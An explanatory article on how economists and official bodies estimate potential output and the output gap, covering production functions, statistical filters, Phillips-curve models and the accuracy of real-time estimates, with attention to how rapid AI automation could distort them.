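# Estimating potential output and the output gap during rapid AI automation

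## What are potential output and the output gap?

Potential output is the highest level of output an economy can sustain without raising inflation. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, expressed as a percentage of potential output. When the gap is negative, the economy has slack, meaning workers and equipment that firms could put to use without raising inflation. When it is positive, the economy is producing more than it can sustain, and inflation tends to rise. Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, adjusted for price changes. Older American sources use gross national product (GNP), a similar measure.

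Central banks consider the output gap when they set interest rates, and budget offices base their forecasts on potential output. Statisticians can add up GDP from records of sales, wages and taxes, but no such records exist for what the economy could have produced, so economists have to infer it.

### From full employment to stable inflation

Fontanari, Palumbo and Salvatori (2019), in *Potential Output in Theory and Practice*, trace the measure of potential output to a question that the American economist Arthur Okun asked in 1962: "how much output can the economy produce under conditions of full employment?" Answering it required a number for full employment. In *Toward Full Recovery* (1962), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, chose an unemployment rate of 4 percent. Unemployment could not be zero because some workers are always between jobs, and the Council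 thought that seriously trying to get close to zero would cause high inflation. It took full employment to be the point past which more spending would bring small gains in jobs and output and large increases in prices and wages. Unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in 1961, and the Council estimated that the country produced $40 billion less that year than it could have.

Later Councils changed the number, and then came to identify maximum employment with the natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with stable inflation, according to Herren's *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate*. They usually explained adjustments to the rate by changes in the mix of ages, education and sexes in the labour force.

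Official definitions of potential output today are based on what an economy can sustain. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, defines potential GDP in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) as "maximum sustainable output", the amount the economy could produce with labour and capital working at their highest sustainable rates. The Bank of Canada's *Potential output and the nominal neutral rate of interest* (2026) defines potential output as the highest sustainable level of activity that keeps inflation at the bank's 2 percent target.

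Fontanari and colleagues argue that modern estimates of potential output have lost part of Okun's original concept. Okun treated potential as a target that actual output could fall far short of for years. Modern estimates, they argue, end up close to a moving average of actual output, so a long slump lowers estimated potential too, and very large gaps never appear. This is a serious criticism of the methods, but it slightly overstates how much the definition has changed, because the Council already had inflation in mind when it picked 4 percent unemployment. It called the experience of 1955–57 "sobering" because prices had risen uncomfortably fast when unemployment was near 4 percent.

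Under all of these definitions, output can exceed potential for a while. Arnold (2001) wrote in *CBO's Method for Estimating Potential Output* that potential is "not a technical ceiling on output that cannot be exceeded". The 1962 Council listed some of the ways firms can exceed it: using more overtime, recruiting from far away, drawing in people who had not been in the labour force, and bringing obsolete machinery back into use. The extra output costs more to produce, which eventually raises prices.

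### Putting a number on the gap

With Y for actual output and Y* for potential, the gap is

gap = 100 × (Y − Y*) / Y*

The Council put actual output in 1961 at about $521 billion and potential output at $561 billion. The output gap was therefore 100 × (521 − 561) / 561, or about −7 percent.

The size and sign of the output gap depend on potential output, Y*. Suppose an economy produced 1,000 last year, exactly its potential, and produces 1,030 this year. If potential has grown to 1,010, the gap is about +2 percent. The economy is overheating, and the central bank should probably cool it. If new technology has instead raised potential to 1,050, the same output of 1,030 leaves a gap of about −1.9 percent, and there is room for more spending and more jobs.

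The Council's own measure of potential output was a simple trend line. Clark's *Potential GNP in the United States, 1948-1980* describes the series that became standard, which started at actual GNP in mid-1955 and grew from there at 3.5 percent a year. The Council's detailed estimate of the 1961 shortfall matched the $40 billion implied by the trend line, and the Council took this as support for both. But such a trend line assumes that the economy's capacity will keep growing at its recent pace.

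### What makes potential output grow

Output can be split into parts by simple accounting. The Boston Fed economist McNees used this identity in 1991:

output = output per hour × hours per worker × share of the labour force in work × share of the working-age population in the labour force × working-age population

Between 1950 and 1989 US output grew by 3.4 percent a year. Growth in labour productivity (output per hour) contributed 1.9 points of that, and growth in the working-age population contributed 1.4 points. The share of the labour force in work contributed nothing over the whole period, although it was the most important factor in year-to-year swings. This is roughly the distinction between potential output and the output gap. Population growth and trend productivity growth, which excludes short-run swings, drive potential output over the long run, while changes in unemployment move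 actual output above or below it.

Productivity is harder to forecast than population, since most of next decade's workers are already alive. McNees reports that productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1950 to 1969 and by 1.2 percent a year from 1970 to 1989, and found the slowdown extremely difficult to explain even in hindsight.

Labour productivity can rise through capital deepening or through growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Capital deepening means more capital per hour worked, as when a firm buys its staff better machines or rents them more computing power. TFP is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It rises when, for example, a firm reorganises its work and produces more with the same people and machines. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors. CBO builds its estimate of potential output mainly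 from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock and potential TFP (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). In its February 2026 outlook, CBO projected that US potential GDP would grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

### Unemployment and Okun's law

The natural rate of unemployment, written u*, is the rate consistent with stable inflation. Economists also call it the NAIRU, short for non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. In February 2026, CBO estimated it at 4.2 percent and expected actual unemployment to reach 4.6 percent during the year, which would mean modest slack.

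Okun's law converts an unemployment gap into an output gap. In Okun's data, from 1947 to 1960, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 3.3 percent less GNP, which the Council rounded to 3 percent. By that rule, lowering unemployment from 6.7 percent to 4 percent in 1961 would have raised output by about 8 percent of its actual level, or roughly the $40 billion.

According to the Council, one extra point of unemployment meant a three-point loss of output because a weak economy also keeps people out of the labour force, shortens the working week and lowers productivity. Unemployment, the smaller labour force and shorter hours together accounted for $24 billion of the shortfall, and lower productivity for the other $16 billion. Firms are slow to lay people off in a recession, so their remaining staff are underused, and output per hour recovers when orders do. Estimates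 of this productivity effect from past evidence ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion, and the Council chose a figure near the middle.

Okun's law is an empirical regularity, and Okun warned against using it when unemployment was outside the range he had observed, about 3 to 7.5 percent. It can also mislead inside that range. From the first quarter of 1961 to the last, US output rose by $37 billion at an annual rate, while nonfarm employment rose by only about 1.5 percent, because output per hour jumped by probably more than 6 percent in nine months. The Council attributed the jump to firms regaining efficiency they had lost in the recession. It therefore counted $23 billion of the $37 billion as a narrowing of the gap and the rest as growth in potential. If it had attributed the jump to a technological advance, it would have raised its estimate of potential and found much more slack remaining.

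### Inflation and the Phillips curve

If potential output is the most an economy can produce without raising inflation, economists should be able to use inflation to estimate it. They do this with the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and the rise in wages or prices. In the version behind most official estimates, inflation rises when unemployment is below u* and falls when unemployment is above it, so an economist who sees inflation rising can infer that output is above potential.

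Inferring the output gap from inflation requires a reliable Phillips curve. Fontanari and colleagues cite studies finding that the curve has become very flat in several advanced economies, especially since the recession of 2007–09. When the curve is flat, even a large gap barely moves inflation, so steady inflation is compatible with a wide range of gaps. Oil and import prices also move inflation, for reasons that have little to do with domestic capacity. Fontanari and colleagues conclude that potential should be estimated without using the natural rate or inflation data. Official institutions have not adopted this approach, and it is hard to see how they could while they define potential in terms of inflation.

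### From a gap to an interest rate

The neutral interest rate, written r*, is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Like potential output, it has to be estimated. Central banks often quote it in nominal terms, without subtracting inflation. The Bank of Canada, for example, puts the US nominal neutral rate at 2.5 to 3.5 percent, which is 0.5 to 1.5 percent in real terms if inflation is 2 percent.

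The best-known formula for getting from a gap to an interest rate comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. The rule that Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed is

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the US Federal Reserve controls, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap in percent. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the neutral real rate. With inflation on target and no gap, the federal funds rate is 4 percent. Each percentage point of output gap moves the rate by half a percentage point.

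The table applies the rule to the invented economy with output of 1,030, assuming inflation of 2 percent.

| Potential output | Output gap | Interest rate under the Taylor rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,010 | +2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,030 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 1,050 | −1.9% | 3.0% |

So a disagreement about potential, with no disagreement at all about the data, is worth two percentage points on the interest rate.

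Taylor's rule closely matched Federal Reserve policy from 1987 to 1992, apart from a cut in rates after the 1987 stock market crash. For Y*, Taylor used a trend growing at 2.2 percent a year, and chose a neutral rate of 2 percent because it was close to this growth rate. If trend growth changes, both Y* and the neutral rate may need to change, and these changes can have opposite effects on the interest rate the rule prescribes. A higher level of potential output means more slack and a lower interest rate, while a higher neutral rate means a higher interest rate. Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically, and wrote that judging potential output involves predictions about productivity, labour-force participation and the natural rate of unemployment, which are difficult to reduce to algebra.

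### Who relies on the estimates

The output gap is among the main concerns of central banks. Kuttner (1992), in *Monetary policy with uncertain estimates of potential output*, reasoned that if potential output measures what an economy can produce without adding to inflation, policy should keep output as close to potential as possible, but added that there was little agreement on how best to measure potential.

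Budget offices rely on the level of potential output even more than on the gap. Under the method Arnold described in 2001, CBO forecast actual GDP for only two years of its ten-year projections and assumed that output would move gradually to potential over the other eight. Most of the projected tax base therefore depended on CBO's estimate of potential output.

In the European Union, the estimates have had legal weight. Under the fiscal rules described by Fontanari and colleagues in 2019, member states had to meet a target for the structural budget balance, which is the balance a government would record if output were at potential. Estimated potential growth also limited how fast public spending could rise. A government could therefore break the rules without changing its taxes or spending, because economists had revised an estimate.

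This works tolerably well when potential output grows steadily, because a trend line is then a fair guide to it. AI could change the pace of growth quickly, and nobody can observe Y* as that happens. The Bank of Canada expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of Canadian potential output from 2026 to 2028, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the level. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the bank raised its estimate of potential output for 2025 by 1.4 percent, as much as AI would add in seven years at that rate. It did so mostly because of higher estimated productivity, based on revised data on GDP and the capital stock and an assumed contribution from AI. The revisions also raised actual GDP, so the output gap may have changed by less.

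## How do authorities estimate potential output?

CBO and the Bank of Canada both build their estimates on a production function, an equation for how much output an economy gets from its capital and labour. Economists also fit trends to GDP, combine GDP with inflation data, or simulate an economy in which prices adjust instantly. These methods can give quite different answers, and it is hard to show that any of them is right because there is no true series to check the estimates against (Guisinger, Owyang and Shell 2018, *Comparing Measures of Potential Output*). Every method assumes that something about the economy stays the same, and fast automation could change it.

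### The production function

The usual choice is the Cobb–Douglas function

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income. According to Guisinger and colleagues, CBO sets α at 0.3 because owners of capital have historically received about 30 percent of total income. In percentage changes, the equation becomes approximately

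%ΔY = α · %ΔK + (1−α) · %ΔL + %ΔA

With α at 0.3, 10 percent more capital raises output by about 3 percent, and 10 percent more hours raise it by about 7 percent.

Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labour, but they have no direct measure of A. Growth accounting means putting the three measured growth rates into the equation and solving for the fourth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this every year. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. With a weight of 0.4 on capital, the calculation is:

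| Component | Growth in 2025 | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| TFP (the remainder) | | | 0.86 |
| Output | 2.6% | | 2.60 |

BLS recalculates its weights every year from each input's share of total costs, but weights of 0.4 and 0.6 roughly reproduce its figure of 1.7 percent for the two inputs combined. BLS puts TFP growth at 0.8 percent, and the small difference comes from rounding. With CBO's capital share of 0.3, the same data would give TFP growth of 1.0 percent. Hours grew by only 0.4 percent. The rest of the growth in the labour figure came from shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce, which BLS weights by wages.

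To estimate the growth of potential rather than actual output, an economist keeps the capital term and replaces labour and TFP with their trends. Economists can disagree most about the trend in TFP. According to BLS, TFP grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. If labour keeps its 2025 growth rate, the higher figure gives potential growth of 3.0 percent a year and the lower one gives 2.3 percent. After ten years, the two estimates of potential output would differ by about 7 percent.

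### How CBO fills in the equation

CBO divides the economy into five sectors: nonfarm business, government, farms, households and nonprofit institutions, and housing. It applies the full production function only to nonfarm business, which produced 76 percent of GDP in 2000. For the other sectors, the method Arnold described uses simpler equations that relate output to whichever input matters more in that sector. Potential output in housing is close to actual output, since the business cycle hardly affects the shelter that existing houses provide.

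For labour, CBO calculates

potential hours = average hours per worker × (1 − u*) × potential labour force

The potential labour force is the working-age population multiplied by the share of that population that would be in the labour force if output were at potential. CBO uses past business cycles to estimate how much the labour force shrinks when unemployment is above u*, then calculates how large it would be with unemployment at u*. Population changes can quickly alter the potential labour force. The Federal Reserve (2026), using CBO's participation rates, calculated that the US potential labour force would almost stop growing in 2026 because slow population growth would barely offset falling participation.

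The estimate of u* comes from the past relation between unemployment and inflation, so the production function also depends on a Phillips curve. Changes in u* have a moderate effect on potential output. If u* rose from 4.2 to 5.2 percent because automation made it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs, potential hours would fall by about 1 percent and potential output by about 0.7 percent.

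CBO measures capital with an index of the services that the capital stock provides. The index covers computers, software, communications equipment, other equipment, buildings, inventories and land, and weights each type by its share of capital costs. A dollar of software counts for more than a dollar of office building, because software soon becomes obsolete and has to earn back its cost in a few years. CBO doesn't adjust the index for the business cycle, because an idle factory could still produce. For the most recent year, BLS distinguishes only six types of asset instead of the usual 90, and groups computers with all other business equipment. First estimates of capital services could therefore be quite inaccurate during a rush to build data centres.

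TFP is the last input. For past years, CBO takes the remainder from growth accounting and removes the business cycle by fitting straight-line trends. Betz reports that CBO bases its long-run forecast on a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years, then adjusts for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period. For example, CBO estimated that recent immigrants would hold down TFP growth for about five years, because they were younger and less educated on average than other workers, but that the scientists and engineers among them would slowly raise it through innovation.

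A 25-year average is a sensible forecast if TFP follows a stable path. But if TFP growth jumps from 1 percent a year to 3 percent and stays there, an average that weights all 25 years equally rises by only 0.08 percentage points after one year and 0.4 after five, compared with a true increase of 2 points. Giving recent years more weight would make the average respond faster, but CBO would still have to rely mostly on its adjustments to account for the change.

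The fixed capital share is another weak point. In a Cobb–Douglas function, capital's share of income stays at α however cheap machines become, which may be wrong if machines start to do most of the work that people do now. If capital grows by 5 percent a year, increasing α from 0.3 to 0.4 raises capital's contribution to output growth from 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

CBO has good reason to have kept this method for decades despite these problems. Its budget projections need consistent forecasts of wages, profits, saving and investment, and Shackleton (2018), in *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO’s Forecasting Growth Model*, explains that the estimate of potential output helps to keep them consistent. In CBO's model, a larger budget surplus raises national saving, which adds to the capital stock and so to potential output, an effect that a trend line through GDP could not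 show.

### How the Bank of Canada adds it up

The Bank of Canada's staff use the same equation in a different arrangement. de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing global potential output growth*, write it as

%ΔY = α · %Δ(K/L) + %ΔL + %ΔTFP

The first term is capital deepening, which together with TFP growth makes up labour productivity growth. Potential output therefore grows at the sum of the trend growth rates of labour input and labour productivity. Like CBO, the staff use the actual capital stock, on the grounds that it sets the current limit on what an economy can produce.

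In *Potential output in Canada*, Chernoff, Houle and colleagues (2026) apply this approach, building trend labour input from the working-age population, the trend employment rate and trend average hours. They expect the working-age population to grow by about 0.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, down from 1.4 percent in 2025, because Canada is admitting fewer newcomers. Ageing pulls down the employment rate and average hours, so labour input adds almost nothing to potential growth over those years. Trend labour productivity adds 1.4 percentage points a year.

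The two parts are linked. When Canada's population grew very fast in 2023 and 2024, investment did not keep up, which held down capital per hour, and trend labour productivity hardly grew. Slower population growth now has the opposite effect. Almost all of Canada's projected potential growth therefore comes from productivity, which is the harder part to forecast. Chernoff and colleagues project potential growth of 1.8 percent in 2029, with a range of 1.3 to 2.3 percent. They get the range by adding up the effects of different assumptions about population, AI and tariffs, so it depends on which risks they chose to include.

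Two institutions can use nearly the same method and still produce different estimates. De Munnik and colleagues project US potential growth of 2.3 or 2.4 percent in each year from 2026 to 2029, compared with CBO's 2.1 percent. Both projections include some benefit from AI.

### Filters on output alone

Filters use only past GDP, usually in logarithms so that a straight line means a constant growth rate. A filter splits the series into a trend, which economists treat as potential output, and a cycle, which they treat as the output gap.

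The simplest filter is a straight line through the data, much like the Council of Economic Advisers' trend line. If growth changes, the line will be wrong for years. Economists can put a bend in the line, but they have to know that growth has changed. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested a line with a bend at the end of 1973, when US growth slowed, and judged that an economist could not reasonably have included the bend before 1977.

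The Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter allows the trend to bend all the time, but only gently. With y for the logarithm of output and y* for its trend, it chooses the trend that minimises

Σ (y_t − y*_t)² + λ Σ [(y*_{t+1} − y*_t) − (y*_t − y*_{t−1})]²

The first sum grows when the trend is far from actual output, and the second grows when the trend's growth rate changes from one quarter to the next. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals actual output, so there is never a gap. If λ is extremely large, the trend is a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data.

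In the middle of a series, the filter can use data from before and after each quarter, but for the latest quarter it has no later data. Suppose AI permanently raises both potential and actual output by 1 percent in a single quarter. With λ at 1,600 and a long history of data, the estimated trend for that quarter rises by only about 0.2 percent, and the other 0.8 percent appears as a positive output gap. A central bank using this estimate would conclude that the economy was overheating. If output stayed high, later estimates for the same quarter would include more of the rise in the trend.

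The filter can also make the opposite error and understate potential output. If AI gave firms a lot of new capacity and they left it unused because demand was weak, GDP would not change, and neither would any trend calculated from GDP alone. Guisinger and colleagues report a related objection from CBO, that a filtered series is "trend output" rather than potential output because nothing ties it to stable inflation. The HP filter can also create false fluctuations in the trend if the data do not have the properties it assumes, and the economist James Hamilton titled a 2017 manuscript on it "Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter".

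### Letting the data choose the trend

In the HP filter, somebody has to choose λ. Unobserved-components models estimate the equivalent from the data. They also start from output as the sum of a trend and a cycle,

y_t = y*_t + c_t

and then specify how each part moves. In a model that Mark Watson published in 1986, the trend and the cycle follow

y*_t = δ + y*_{t−1} + η_t

c_t = ρ₁c_{t−1} + ρ₂c_{t−2} + ε_t

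Each quarter, the trend grows by a constant δ plus a random shock η, which permanently changes the trend's level. The cycle depends on its own last two values plus a shock ε, whose effect fades over time. In a version by Andrew Harvey and Peter Clark, the growth rate δ can also drift.

Economists estimate the trend and cycle with the Kalman filter, a procedure that works through the data one quarter at a time:

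1. Predict this quarter's output from last quarter's estimates of the trend and the cycle.
2. Compare the prediction with the output that statisticians report.
3. Divide the surprise between trend and cycle. If shocks to the trend have usually been large compared with shocks to the cycle, more of the surprise goes to the trend.
4. Use the new estimates to predict the next quarter.

A second pass, backwards through the data, then uses later observations to improve the estimates for earlier quarters. The HP filter is a special case in which the relative size of the shocks is fixed in advance and the cycle has no persistence. Assuming no persistence is odd, because recessions last several quarters.

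The Kalman filter also gives a margin of error, which a simple trend line does not. But the model estimates the sizes of the shocks from past data. If technology has moved the trend only slowly for fifty years, the model will attribute most of a sudden rise in output to the cycle. Watson's version also assumes a constant trend growth rate, δ, so it cannot represent a lasting acceleration. The Harvey–Clark version can, but how quickly it adapts depends on how much trend growth has drifted in the past.

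The choice of filter can matter a lot after a large shock. Guisinger and colleagues compared estimates for the United States after the recession of 2007–09. With the HP filter, output was below potential only until mid-2011. CBO's estimate showed output still below potential in 2016. In the unobserved-components model, the gap kept widening during the recovery.

### Adding inflation

Some models use inflation to help separate the trend from the cycle. Stefan Gerlach and Frank Smets added a Phillips curve to the Harvey–Clark model. Leaving out some terms for past shocks, it is

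Δπ_t = φ₁ + φ₂c_t + e_t

where Δπ is the change in inflation, c is the output gap and e is a shock to inflation. The Kalman filter now has two surprises to explain each quarter, one in output and one in inflation. If output jumps and inflation rises with it, the estimated gap goes up. If output jumps and inflation stays where it was, more of the jump goes into potential.

Guisinger and colleagues found that adding inflation to a model of potential output can change the estimates considerably. Of six measures, only their model with inflation put US output above potential throughout the 2000s. They see this as consistent with the view that part of the productivity growth of the IT boom was unsustainable. A model that includes inflation seems to be what a central bank needs during rapid automation, when it has to decide whether a boom comes from new capacity or from too much spending.

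However, the method works only if φ₂ is reasonably large and stable. When the Phillips curve is flat, φ₂ is close to zero and the model is little better than a filter on output alone. Orphanides and van Norden found that models that used inflation were no more reliable in practice than those that didn't. The Phillips curve in Gerlach and Smets's model adds six parameters, each of which can be wrong.

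AI could change φ₂ directly. Workers who fear replacement may not ask for higher wages even when jobs are plentiful, so inflation could stay low even with output above potential. Tariffs can also bias the estimate. CBO expects the 2025 tariffs to keep US inflation elevated in 2026. A Phillips curve with no term for tariffs would attribute some of that inflation to a positive output gap, which might hide a real increase in potential.

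### Output under flexible prices

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models start from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions, and add random shocks to things such as technology and spending. In most of the models that central banks use, prices and wages adjust slowly. Potential output in these models is the output the economy would produce if all prices and wages were flexible.

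To estimate potential output, economists fit the model to past data such as output, inflation and interest rates. They then work out which shocks would have produced those data, and run the same shocks through a version of the model with flexible prices. Output in that version is potential output, and the difference between actual and potential output is the output gap. The gap exists only because prices and wages are slow to adjust.

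Under this definition, a new technology can raise potential output immediately and an energy shortage can lower it, so output may fall sharply without opening a gap. Basu and Fernald (2009) write in *What do we know and not know about potential output?* that few, if any, modern macroeconomic models imply a smooth path for potential output over the business cycle. They also criticise the simple one-sector production function because it does not capture the importance of rapid technical change in producing investment goods. That criticism seems relevant to AI, because the computing equipment that firms buy has been improving very fast.

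The real business cycle model is an extreme version in which prices are always flexible and fluctuations in output are efficient responses to shocks. Kuttner observed that estimating potential output has no role in this framework.

DSGE models do not need a smooth trend, which is an advantage when technology changes quickly, but their estimates depend heavily on other assumptions. Economists have to specify how firms combine capital and labour, how slowly prices change, and how large and lasting shocks to technology tend to be, and they usually keep these features constant over the whole period. Many of these models use a Cobb–Douglas production function, with the same fixed capital share as CBO's. If past technology shocks were small, a model fitted to past data will tend to attribute part of a sudden surge in output to other shocks, such as higher spending. The estimate of potential output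 would then be too low, as it would be with a filter.

### How much judgement is involved

To test whether the choice of method matters for interest rates, Guisinger and colleagues put six measures of potential output into the Taylor rule, using US data from 1950 to 2015. The recommended rates were nearly the same except in the early years. This is only partly reassuring, because the estimates of potential differed most at the beginning and end of the data and around turning points, and central banks always have to rely on estimates for the end of the data. The recommended rates also changed noticeably when the researchers used the data available at different dates.

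Official estimates of potential output rely on many judgements as well as formulas. Orphanides and van Norden note that statistical methods cannot fully capture these judgements, and that the methods themselves have changed over time. After the technology boom of the late 1990s, for example, CBO began to count software and communications equipment as separate types of capital. To estimate the economic effects of the 2025 law that changed US taxes and spending, including its effects on potential output, CBO (2026) relied on research, data, consultation with experts and its own understanding of federal programmes. It acknowledged that the evidence was better for some parts of the law than for others.

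Authorities also have to decide how smooth to assume potential output is. Anderson (2009) describes a comment on this choice by the economist Gregor Smith, who was discussing the Bank of Canada's procedure at the time, which combined a filter using several data series with a separate projection model. Smith argued that a central bank can assume potential is smooth and respond quickly to the gaps it finds, or assume potential moves around a lot and respond less. Both approaches can lead to similar interest rates, so it is hard to tell from a bank's past decisions which one it was following.

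Economists have to use judgement when they expect the future to differ from the past. For example, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, which it could not have forecast by averaging past TFP growth.

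## How accurate are the first estimates?

Central banks set interest rates using the first, or real-time, estimates of the output gap, which economists make before statisticians finish revising GDP and before anyone knows what the economy did next. The revision for a given quarter is the difference between a later estimate and the real-time one. The later estimate may also be wrong, so revisions probably understate the true errors.

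### Eight methods on thirty years of data

Orphanides and van Norden tested eight methods on US data. Three fit a trend to GDP: a straight line, a line with a bend in 1973, and a curve. The others are the HP filter, the Watson and Harvey–Clark models, and two versions of those models that add a Phillips curve, one by Kuttner and one by Gerlach and Smets. For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, the researchers applied each method to the GDP data available at the time and kept only the estimate for the latest quarter. They then applied the same methods to the data published in early 2000 and called the results final, though they warned that "final" output figures don't stay final for long.

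In the table, the typical gap is the standard deviation of the final estimates, and the typical revision is the root mean square of the revisions, an average that gives more weight to large ones.

| Method | Correlation of real-time and final gaps | Typical gap (% of output) | Typical revision (points) | Quarters with the wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.89 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 49% |
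| Line with a bend | 0.82 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Curve | 0.58 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 35% |
| HP filter | 0.49 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Watson | 0.89 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 0.88 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical output gap. Two of them correctly showed whether output was above or below potential only about half the time.

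A method's real-time gaps can be highly correlated with its final gaps and still be inaccurate. The straight line has a correlation of 0.89, but its real-time gaps averaged −3.5 percent and its final gaps averaged +1.3 percent. An economist using it would have known roughly when the economy was getting stronger or weaker, but would have seen slack that mostly wasn't there. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight line's gap was extremely negative in real time but close to zero with the final data.

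The errors also lasted. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next quarter's ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. An unusually large error halves in about three quarters at 0.80 and in about four years at 0.96. Around the peaks of business cycles, when a central bank most needs to know that the economy is overheating, all eight methods underestimated the gap on average, seven of them by more than 1.5 points.

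### Where the revisions come from

Orphanides and van Norden separated the causes of the revisions by changing one thing at a time:

1. They applied each method to the data published in 2000, but left out everything after the quarter in question. The change from the real-time estimate is the effect of revised GDP data.
2. For the four unobserved-components models, they then estimated the parameters from the whole period, while still leaving out later quarters when calculating the gap. This gives the effect of new parameter estimates.
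3. Finally, they let the models use all the data to calculate the gap. The remaining change is hindsight, since what output did next helps to show how much of an earlier movement was trend.

The table gives the typical size of each effect in percentage points. The sizes do not add up to the total because the effects can partly cancel each other.

| Model | Revised data | New parameters | Hindsight | Total revision |
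| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watson | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Kuttner | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Harvey–Clark | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Gerlach–Smets | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The Watson and Kuttner models assume a constant trend growth rate. US growth slowed over these decades, so their estimates of that rate kept falling as new data came in, which also lowered their estimates of past potential. An acceleration caused by AI would push both estimates up instead. The Harvey–Clark model lets trend growth drift, which made its parameters much more stable, but it could distinguish a change in trend from a cycle only once later data were available. The HP filter has no parameters to estimate, but data revisions typically changed its results by 0.7 points, and the addition of later data changed them by 1.6 points.

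Orphanides and van Norden concluded that most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the data. Better GDP statistics would therefore help only a little.

The models' margins of error are a limited safeguard. For the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the 95 percent margin included zero in almost every quarter from 1966 to 1997, even with the final data, so an economist could hardly ever be confident that output was above or below potential. The Watson and Kuttner models had narrower margins on average once the researchers allowed for uncertain parameters, but the revisions were significantly larger than those margins implied. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reports that in the euro area, too, both the real-time gaps and the measures of uncertainty around them could be unreliable.

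### The record since 1993

In August 2026, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz updated the US record in Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. They compared real-time output gaps with current estimates for 111 quarters between 1993 and early 2026. The average revision, ignoring its sign, was 1.2 percentage points, enough to change the interest rate under the Taylor rule by 0.6 points. The real-time gap had the wrong sign in 21 quarters (19 percent).

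These errors persist for years, so a central bank can't get a fairly good estimate by averaging several quarters. From 2002 to 2014, every real-time estimate of the gap was too low, by 1.5 points on average. The estimates were then too high for five years, and too low again in 2021, when they first showed slack although economists now think output was above potential. This persistence is one reason some economists prefer interest-rate rules that do not use the level of the gap.

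The comparison has a weakness for 1996 to 2020, because the real-time gaps come from Federal Reserve staff while the current estimates use CBO's figures for potential output. Some of the measured revision therefore reflects disagreement between the two institutions, and a constant difference in method would look like an error that never changes sign. A constant difference can't explain the whole pattern, because the sign changed in the mid-2010s while the sources stayed the same.

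### Did the Federal Reserve's estimates improve?

Federal Reserve staff estimate the output gap before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, using several models and their own judgement. Their early estimates were about as inaccurate as those from the statistical methods. For 1980 to 1992, the typical revision was 2.8 percentage points, larger than the typical gap of 2.4 percent.

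Edge and Rudd (2012), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that the staff had become much better at estimating the gap in real time. From 1996 to 2006 the typical revision was 0.7 percentage points, about half the typical gap of 1.5 percent. To test whether a calmer economy explained the improvement, Edge and Rudd also ran six of Orphanides and van Norden's methods on recent data. Five of them showed no improvement relative to the size of the gap, which suggests that the staff improved because of their judgement or their use of several models at once. The staff's errors were still persistent, with a correlation of 0.91 from one estimate to the next, very likely in part because the staff were slow to recognise that productivity growth had increased in the 1990s.

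Quast and Wolters (2023) replied in *The Federal Reserve’s Output Gap* that this improvement depended on which estimates count as final. The published version of Edge and Rudd's paper covers 1994 to 2006 and treats the staff's October 2008 estimates as final. On that basis, the typical revision fell from 1.13 times the typical gap in 1980–92 to 0.53 times in 1994–2006. When Quast and Wolters used the staff's December 2016 estimates instead, the 1994–2006 figure rose to 0.92.

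Much of the difference came from one revision in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimates of potential output as far back as 2001 and raised them for 1994 to 2000. They had also made large revisions in 2002 and 2010, each time after a recession. An estimate can therefore look settled for years and still change after the next recession. A good recent record may only mean that the staff have not yet had a reason to reconsider their estimates.

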